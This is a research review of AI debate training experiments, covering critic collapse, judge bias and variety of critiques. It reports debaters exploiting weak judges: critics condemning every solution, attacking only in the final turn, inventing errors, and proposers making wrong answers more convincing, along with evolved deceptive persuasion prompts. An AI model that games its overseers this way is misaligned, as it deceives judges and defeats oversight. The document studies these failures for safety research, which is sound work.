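Cross-play cannot reveal an objection that the critic never tried. All the critics came from the same run, so they could share the same omission. A critic that has stopped improving may have found the best replies or may have lost the variety it needed to discover better ones. The frozen-debater test that Buhl and colleagues propose could help tell these two cases apart.

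### A critic that attacked every solution

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment in which the critic exploited the judge much more openly. In that experiment, copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B debated the harder questions in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged them. The experiment's main results come from one random seed.

The critic learned to condemn every proposal, correct or not, as inadequate, using strong emotive language. The researchers call these attacks *spurious critiques*. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to agree with the proposal at first and attack it only in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After the first 50 training steps of that version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising,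 and ended higher than in consultancy, where no critic argued back, but lower than with training on correct answers.

A fall in the judge's accuracy need not stop the proposer from learning. Let $a_c$ be the probability that the judge accepts a correct solution and $a_w$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The average reward for being correct exceeds the reward for being wrong by

$$D = a_c - a_w$$

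Training compared each solution's reward with the average for other solutions to the same problem, so a general fall in acceptance did not matter by itself. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then right 84% of the time, and $D$ is 0.50. If harsh critiques cut the acceptance rates to 35% and 5%, the verdicts are right only 47% of the time, but $D$ is still 0.30, so correct solutions still earn a higher reward on average.

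There is a limit to how harsh the critic can become. If the judge accepts only 2% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, $D$ is 0.01, and almost any other feature the judge likes could influence training more. This may have happened in Google DeepMind's runs without a word limit, where the critic won nearly every debate and accuracy collapsed. The correlation that Kenton and colleagues tracked is zero exactly when $D$ is zero.

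The Qwen experiment therefore counts against the simplest version of the claim that a collapsed critic defeats oversight. Its critic attacked correct and incorrect solutions alike, which should be the most harmful kind of collapse, yet the proposer still improved. Presumably the judge could still partly tell good solutions from bad ones, even after the attacks had made it too strict with both.

The rise in accuracy does not show that the critic helped, because accuracy also rose under consultancy. Debate did better than consultancy, which is evidence for the critic, but that comparison used a single seed and prompts that the researchers had refined more for debate. When Qwen3-30B-A3B itself was the judge, it was almost perfectly accurate at the start, and the training methods gave similar results. The spurious critiques still appeared, though more slowly.

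Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were also too easy. The Qwen model had almost mastered them before training, which they think is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. A judge can also check much of a competition solution on its own. When the judge needs the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, identical attacks on every answer would leave $D$ close to zero.

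How much spurious critiques matter also depends on how the debate is used. In their post, Kenton and colleagues plan to deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible regardless of the facts, and they accept that the critic may lie. This can work if correct answers still receive more reward than wrong ones. But if people rely on the verdict to decide which answers to use, a judge that rejects most correct answers has failed, even if it rewards them more than wrong ones.

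### Training against a judge without an opponent

A positive $D$ is not enough, because a proposer can also raise its reward by making wrong answers more convincing. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this without a critic. Qwen3 models answered grade-school mathematics questions and judged their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained them on pairs of accepted and rejected answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Zhou restricted the models' written reasoning to keep accuracy low.

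With the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. If $A$ is the policy's accuracy, the share of accepted answers is

$$A\,a_c + (1 - A)\,a_w$$

At the start, accuracy $A$ was 0.21, and the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers ($a_c$) and 65% of wrong ones ($a_w$). Raising accuracy by ten percentage points would have increased overall acceptance by about three points, while raising $a_w$ by the same amount would have increased it by about eight. Training increased acceptance by raising $a_w$. In one of the three runs, $a_w$ rose to 0.91 and the gap between the two acceptance rates, $D$, fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

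This incentive shrinks as accuracy rises, because fewer answers are wrong. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model started at 84% accuracy, and after training the judge accepted its answers only 8.6 percentage points more often than they were correct. A critic could also reduce the incentive by making the judge less likely to accept wrong answers. Zhou's experiment shows the problem but had no opponent, so it didn't test whether a critic can solve it.

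Zhou also ran a control with the same algorithm and data but a reward for correct answers. The judge's acceptance rate did not diverge from the ground truth, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. Both runs used DPO, which includes a KL penalty, so the penalty alone cannot have caused the exploitation.

The convincing errors were shorter than the earlier ones. They looked orderly but contained wrong arithmetic, so a limit on length or emphasis would not have caught them. Models from other families also accepted more wrong answers after training, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from 48% to 57% and Gemma-3-12B from 76% to 92%. When Zhou required three judges from different families to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

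Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one did help. In Zhou's test, this reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. But this method depends on the judge usually being able to solve the problem, and debate is meant for problems the judge can't solve.

### Earlier debates about short stories

Debate training produced a more useful style in an older experiment. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B to argue about short stories. Each debater defended an assigned answer to a multiple-choice question. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human judgments, could see only the parts of the story the debaters quoted. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both.

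Training raised the debater's estimated win rate against other checkpoints from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, even though the reward depended only on the judge's confidence in a debater's side, not on the correct answer.

After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. Consultants, who were trained without an opponent, used 70% fewer, though the decrease was barely statistically significant. In their second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in their first. The debater's style also worked on a different judge. Across checkpoints, the correlation between win rates with the training judge and with an untrained GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have learned tactics that suited the training judge in particular.

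Arnesen and colleagues used a modified form of DPO, which makes it possible to estimate how concentrated their target was. Their loss would be lowest if, for two speeches on the same side, the log-odds moved away from the reference model's by

$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\left(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\right)$$

where $r$ is the judge's confidence in that side, β is the KL penalty's weight and γ rescales the reward. (This leaves out a small extra term that favours the better speech.) For debate, γ was 7 and β was 0.5. If one speech earned 0.1 more confidence than another, the target made it about four times as likely as before, relative to the other. An ordinary reverse KL penalty would need β ≈ 0.07 to do the same, about 70 times the commonly used value of 0.001. The target was therefore unusually gentle and would have left less persuasive speeches fairly common.

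The judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both answers. Across all checkpoints, it was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two consultants' speeches side by side, although neither consultant had seen the other's argument. Debates with only one speech per side, which left no room for rebuttal, were as useful as those with two. A loss of variety in the rebuttals is therefore unlikely to have done much damage here.

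### A prover that barely changed

Guan and Hou trained Llama models on prover-estimator debate. Their abstract describes agents that converge to degenerate strategies or collapse into uninformative equilibria, which sounds like direct evidence of mode collapse in debate.

During training, however, the prover's KL from its base model stayed almost flat, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. If training hardly changed the prover, it cannot have made the prover's arguments much less varied.

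The training may have been too short. In their main set-up, Guan and Hou ran up to 100 iterations and updated the prover once every five, which allows only about 20 updates. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, ran for 120 iterations and so received about 24. The rewards were also noisy, because subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and another language model judged whether they were true.

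Guan and Hou call the failure structural and not merely an effect of scale, but they list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among their limitations. The experiment shows that this protocol is hard to train at all with small models, and it provides little evidence about the styles that successful training would produce.

### KL penalties and measures of variety

If the direction of the KL explained the trained models' habits, one would want to compare otherwise identical runs under each direction. These experiments do not offer that comparison, and they measured variety only indirectly:

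| Experiment | KL penalty | Closest measure of variety |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | None described; the algorithm is proprietary | How often one habit appeared |
| Qwen experiment | None described | Reading of transcripts |
| Zhou | Reverse, implicit in DPO | Length of accepted wrong answers |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Reverse, implicit in DPO, β = 0.5 | Amount and repetition of quotations |
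| Guan and Hou | Towards the base model, direction not stated | None |

The short-story experiment is the only debate run with both a clearly reverse KL penalty and substantial learning, and its debaters came to use more evidence. The Qwen critic became repetitive under an objective whose description contains no KL term. The models and tasks differ too much for this comparison to show that reverse KL is harmless, but the worst habits appeared without a known reverse KL penalty.

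### Judge bias, the last word and the critic's reward

The evidence for judge bias is strong. A word limit stopped the critic from winning through length, the critic bluffed more with a weaker judge, and the Qwen critic's spurious critiques developed more slowly with a stronger judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a few judge errors can lead to a large error in what the model learns. A judge that looks accurate before training may therefore have a few weaknesses that training repeatedly exploits.

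Speaking last also gives the critic an advantage. The Qwen critic's late attacks show this most clearly, because they relied on the proposer being unable to respond. Even in a two-turn debate, the critic can adapt to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. But speaking last doesn't fully explain the critic's tactics. When Kenton and colleagues let the proposer give a rebuttal in front of the weakened judge, the critic kept bluffing even though it no longer spoke last, and the proposer then adopted the same emphatic tactics in its rebuttals.

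The critic's reward makes the problem worse because the critic receives it for a rejection whether or not the critique is true. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer soon ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, since correct answers were easier to defend, but the critic kept inventing errors throughout training.

Rewarding honesty was also difficult. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. The critic could therefore recognise more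 errors than it could convince the judge of. A wider range of styles might have helped, though they did not test this.

Mode collapse through sampling luck seems a less likely cause of the main habits, because luck should lead different runs to different styles. Kenton and colleagues found the same critic behaviour under two quite different prompts, and the Qwen critic, from another model family, also learned to attack emphatically and indiscriminately. These habits seem to earn higher rewards, so changing the direction of the KL would probably slow their spread or preserve a few alternatives without removing the incentive.

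## Debate experiments that leave the model's weights unchanged

A critic can become more skilled and less varied during the same training run, which makes it hard to tell how much harm the loss of variety did. Some researchers instead keep the model's weights fixed and change which of its arguments count, or the instructions it is given for arguing. These experiments involve no KL penalty and no gradient updates, so neither can explain any loss of variety that results.

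### Selecting arguments from a pool

In a 2026 study, which Kenton and colleagues cite as Gould et al., the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated debate training by generating many arguments and favouring the successful ones. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to more than 52,000 texts and cost about $500. A weaker judge, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

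*Best-of-n* selection draws $n$ items at random from a pool and keeps the one with the best score. An item can be drawn more than once, which makes its chance of being kept easy to calculate. If the pool has $N$ items and an item ranks $r$th from the bottom, its probability is

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the probability that no drawn item ranks above the given one, and the second is the probability that every drawn item ranks below it. With 50 critiques and $n = 1$, each critique has a 2% chance of being selected. With $n = 10$, the strongest has an 18% chance and the top five together have a 65% chance. With $n = 20$, these rise to 33% and 88%. As $n$ grows further, the strongest critique's chance approaches 100%.

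At $n = 10$, the KL from the selected distribution to the original pool is about 1.4. A debater that switched entirely to a style it had used 10% of the time would have a KL of 2.3, so selection produces a substantial but incomplete shift.

Arcadia Alignment applies the selection from the end of the debate backwards. For a debate without rebuttals, it works like this:

1. For each solution, weight the critiques by best-of-$m$ selection, favouring those that leave the judge least convinced by the solution.
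2. Average the judge's scores with these weights to get one value for the solution.
3. Apply best-of-$n$ selection to the solutions, using these values as their scores.
4. Calculate the probability that the selected solution is correct.

Suppose a correct sorting program scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 after four different critiques. A faulty program scores 0.95 after three critiques and 0.10 after the fourth, which gives an input that crashes it. With $m = 1$, the values are plain averages, 0.70 for the correct program and 0.74 for the faulty one, so selection favours the faulty program. With $m = 4$, the most damaging critique of each program gets 68% of the weight, so the values become 0.63 and 0.37, and selection favours the correct program.

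Only the order of the solutions matters in the third step, so selecting stronger critiques can improve accuracy only by moving a correct solution above an incorrect one. If the plain averages already put them in the right order, even a strong critique of the incorrect solution does not improve accuracy.

### Adding a critic and selecting its best critiques

The main experiments used 28 questions from competitive programming, visual puzzles on coloured grids, and formal proofs that a computer can check. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

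Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming questions, it lowered accuracy while raising the judge's ratings, so selection exploited the judge even without any training. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy and reduced this exploitation. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs.

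The extra rounds also gave the judge more text, so Arcadia Alignment ran a control in which the proposer could reason for as many tokens as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra reasoning did better on formal proofs.

Selecting the most persuasive critiques made no detectable difference in any of the three areas. This result held across three judges and on a separate set of 30 randomly chosen questions. It also held when the judge could reason before deciding, though that test covered only programming.

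This isn't strong evidence that better critiques are useless. Stronger selection puts more weight on fewer critiques, so the estimate becomes noisier as the effect should become larger. When the researchers resampled the questions, solutions and critiques to estimate uncertainty, they could not tell whether an apparent gain on programming questions with rebuttals was real. They say their results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. Accuracy was also close to its ceiling in some debates, which left little room for a stronger critic to improve it.

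At $m = 1$, each solution's value is the average over all 50 critiques, so even the "unoptimised" critic has 50 attempts. The experiment therefore compares an even average with one weighted towards the strongest critiques, not one critique with the best of ten. A follow-up comment under the post reports that averaging the judge's scores over more critiques helped a lot, while picking out the strongest had little effect except on programming questions with rebuttals.

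Averaging might help because different critiques test different parts of a solution, or because it reduces noise in the judge's assessments. Averaging over fifty paraphrases of one objection would also reduce that noise. Nobody counted the distinct objections in the pools, so the result doesn't show whether variety has any value.

### What the stronger critiques contained

Selecting critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions. According to Arcadia Alignment, the stronger critiques on these questions were better at calculating an input on which the program gives a wrong answer. In one published pair of critiques, the program must calculate the expected number of steps for a random walk to visit every point in a network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. The weak critique checked three small cases, concluded that the formula matched each one "accidentally",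 and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. The strong critique checked the same three cases but showed a mismatch in the last one, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

The strong critique's arithmetic was wrong, though. In the last case, a central point is connected to two others. The walk reaches one of them in one step and then takes four more steps on average to reach the other, so the answer is 5. The formula gives 6. The weak critique also gave 6 and so missed the error. The strong critique correctly stated that the formula fails on this input but gave the right answer as 4, and the judge evidently didn't check it.

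The two critiques hardly differ in style or in the cases they try. They differ in a sum, and the winning critique also contained an error. A larger pool can therefore be useful without containing more kinds of argument, because some attempts at the same calculation are better than others. On another question, no critique in the pool found a failing input, and selecting the most persuasive ones lowered accuracy.

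The set-up probably encouraged bluffing. The prompts forbade the critic to concede, even when a solution was correct, and Sonnet could not reason privately before writing. Some critiques raised several false objections before reaching a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

### Habits that selection cannot spread

Each question has its own pool of critiques, and choosing one does not change the pool for the next question. But in reinforcement learning, all questions share one set of weights. Suppose one critique in 1,000 contains a trick that always fools the judge. About 95% of pools of 50 would not contain it, and selecting it from the other pools would not make it more common elsewhere. A trained critic could learn the trick once and use it on every question, as Kenton and colleagues' proposer did with comments written to look like the judge's.

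Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and plans to compare its method with full training runs. The existing results are already in some tension, since a frozen critic did not help in Google DeepMind's preliminary training runs, but an unoptimised critic was enough in Arcadia's experiments. One possible reason is that selecting the best of 20 solutions puts much less pressure on the critic than thousands of training updates, which give the proposer time to learn what a fixed critic misses.

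### Evolving instructions with DebateQD

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) also kept the weights fixed but changed the debater's instructions. Its method, DebateQD, is a quality-diversity algorithm, which keeps the best performers of each kind instead of the best overall.

It starts with 35 short prompts, five in each of seven categories: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. A rationality prompt tells the debater to use logical deduction, one authority prompt reads "You're god", and one emotional appeal prompt tells the debater that its father died yesterday. Two copies of the same model, each with its own prompt, then debate a question about a long text that the judge can't see. Each pair debates four times, so that each debater defends both the correct and the incorrect answer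 and speaks both first and second.

The results give each prompt an Elo rating, as in chess. A prompt with rating $R_i$ should beat one with rating $R_j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. After each tournament, the algorithm discards the lower-rated half of every category, and a language model writes replacements inspired by the survivors. In the inept category it discards the better half, as a check that selection works. This continues for 20 generations.

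Under the persuasion objective, a prompt's rating depends only on whether it wins. Under the truth objective, two prompts form a team, and their rating depends on how often their debate leads the judge to the correct answer. The language model that writes new prompts also receives different instructions, asking for persuasive prompts in one case and truth-seeking pairs in the other, although Reedi and colleagues describe the comparison as changing only the objective.

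They measured the *generalisation gap*, which is accuracy on the questions used during evolution minus accuracy on new ones. The table shows this gap in percentage points for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, averaged over the 15 highest-rated strategies in each condition.

| Questions | 7B, persuasion | 7B, truth | 32B, persuasion | 32B, truth | 72B, persuasion | 72B, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
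| 3 | −2.3 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 | 4.7 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

Persuasion has the lower gap in ten of the twelve comparisons. The headline figure, a gap 13.9 points smaller, comes from the smallest model and only three questions. With so few questions, a negative gap may mean that the new questions were easier. The confidence intervals do little to rule this out, because they come from resampling the strategies, not the questions. With 100 questions, persuasion did better by 3.2 points for the largest model, truth did better by 1.6 points for the middle one, and the smallest showed no clear difference.

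A strategy that learned nothing would have no gap, so a small gap doesn't show good performance either. More usefully, Reedi and colleagues report that persuasion often matched or beat truth on new questions. They also found a correlation of 0.89 between a prompt's persuasion rating and accuracy on new questions, in a run with the smallest model and ten training questions. The deliberately inept prompts were included in that calculation and could account for much of the correlation.

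### Sameness within a category

DebateQD's prompts were more varied than those of a baseline that generated the same number of prompts without evolving them. The average distance between prompt embeddings was 0.366 for DebateQD and 0.296 for the baseline. The arguments these prompts produced may have differed more or less than the prompts themselves.

Variety could still collapse within a category. The deception category began with five ideas: exaggerating qualifications, claiming that everyone agrees, inventing data, lying, and trying to manipulate. By generation 5, lying and inventing data had disappeared from the published examples. By generation 20, all five published prompts opened with "To convincingly win this debate" and told the debater to present itself as the leading authority and cite specific achievements. Those whose text isn't cut off also told it to stress a broad consensus.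 These prompts would fit just as well under authority or social proof.

The gain from this narrowing was small. At generation 15, the original four-word prompt "You try to manipulate" had a rating of 628, while the four long prompts it competed with had ratings from 619 to 645. Five generations later, it was no longer among the published prompts.

Repeatedly copying the winners could explain this narrowing. The model that writes the replacements may also have contributed, because it might start most debate prompts with the same phrase regardless of the examples it receives. Choosing survivors at random instead of keeping the winners would show how much of the narrowing comes from that model.

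The seven categories keep some variety because an emotional prompt never has to outscore a rational one to survive. But Reedi and colleagues did not run the same evolution without categories. Their baseline has neither categories nor repeated selection, so the experiment can't show how much variety the categories preserved or whether that variety made the debaters better. In one run, rationality led for most of the 20 generations before deception overtook it in the last two. If all the prompts had competed in a single pool, selection might well have eliminated whichever of the two was behind.

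### When an untrained critic helps

A varied set of critiques is useful only if critiques help the judge at all. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, this depended on the critic being more accurate than the judge and on the judge checking the critic's claims. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds mathematics to the same researchers' earlier tests on code and grid puzzles.

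Their main measure, *macro-F1*, averages a score for recognising correct answers and a score for recognising incorrect ones. A judge that accepts every answer therefore scores poorly. In one setting, it would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The table shows macro-F1 for five of their eight pairings.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Answer and its defence | Answer and critique | Full debate |
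|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |

Elasky and colleagues compare debate mainly with consultancy, shown in the "answer and its defence" column. In mathematics this comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because both judges did worse when they saw the defence than when they saw the answer alone. For gpt-oss, debate beats consultancy by 6.4 points but is no better than giving the judge just the answer. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate's advantage is 15.5 points over consultancy but only 4.9 over the answer alone. The evidence for gains on code and puzzles is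 much stronger.

A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. More argument on the proposer's side didn't help either. When Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant with its own answer on the code problems, the larger Qwen judge improved by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant, and the smaller one got 5.6 points worse. They did not try a second critic with a different objection, which would have been the relevant test of variety.

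Giving the larger Qwen debaters a judge of their own size cut debate's advantage on code from 14.0 points to 3.3. Scores with debate stayed about the same, but the stronger judge scored higher without it.

Even the judges that benefited seem to have relied heavily on the critic's verdict. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's verdict without scrutiny.

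One commenter objected that these critics, because they could agree with the proposer, were more like assistants to a grader than opponents in a debate. Another pointed out that the critic and judge always came from the same model family and might miss the same errors. Using a critic from another family could be a simple way to get more varied objections without training.

### A test with the critic's quality held fixed

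None of these experiments separates the variety of critiques from their quality, but the pools make it possible. Take a program for which the pool contains at least three different objections, each in three versions:

| | Objection A | Objection B | Objection C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | A1 | B1 | C1 |
| Version 2 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
| Version 3 | A3 | B3 | C3 |

In the repetitive condition, the judge reads one column, such as A1, A2 and A3. In the varied condition, it reads one row, such as A1, B1 and C1. Over the whole grid, both conditions use the same nine critiques and differ only in how they group them, so the critiques' average accuracy, length and persuasiveness are identical. Researchers would compare the judge's accuracy between rows and columns over many programs.

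Half the programs should be correct, with nine false objections each, so that a judge can't score well by rejecting everything. Suppose that only objection A is valid in the faulty programs, and that the judge accepts a valid objection 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. Suppose it also treats repeated objections as one and rejects a program after accepting any objection. After reading columns, which repeat one objection, it would reject 33% of the faulty programs and accept 90% of the correct ones, for an overall accuracy of 62%. After reading rows, which contain different objections, it would reject 84% of the faulty programs and accept 73% of the correct ones, for an overall accuracy of 78%. A judge that decided by majority could be more accurate with columns, because two of the three objections in each row are false.

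Some faulty programs should have three real bugs, one for each objection. Every row and column then contains a valid objection, so any remaining difference would have to come from how the judge responds to the number of points.

The result may depend on which critiques count as making the same point, a problem that *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) also notes for scientific hypotheses. For real bugs in programs, a fairly objective rule is that two critiques make the same point if one repair fixes both failing inputs. This rule can't be applied to false critiques, because there is no bug to repair, so it would help to repeat the analysis with a stricter and a looser definition.

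The same grid could test style. Its three columns would present the same objection using evidence, stepwise logic and emphasis respectively, with three versions in each column. Each row would then contain all three styles. If the judge did no better with a row than with a column, a critic that argued in only one style would do the judge little harm, provided it still found the right points.

The choice of judge could change the answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. The test would need both human and AI judges.

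The experiment would also need far more than 28 questions. Reliably detecting a ten-point difference in accuracy takes roughly 390 independent verdicts per condition, and several verdicts on one program are not independent. If variety proved useful, researchers could then train critics under reverse and forward KL and count how many valid columns each could fill.
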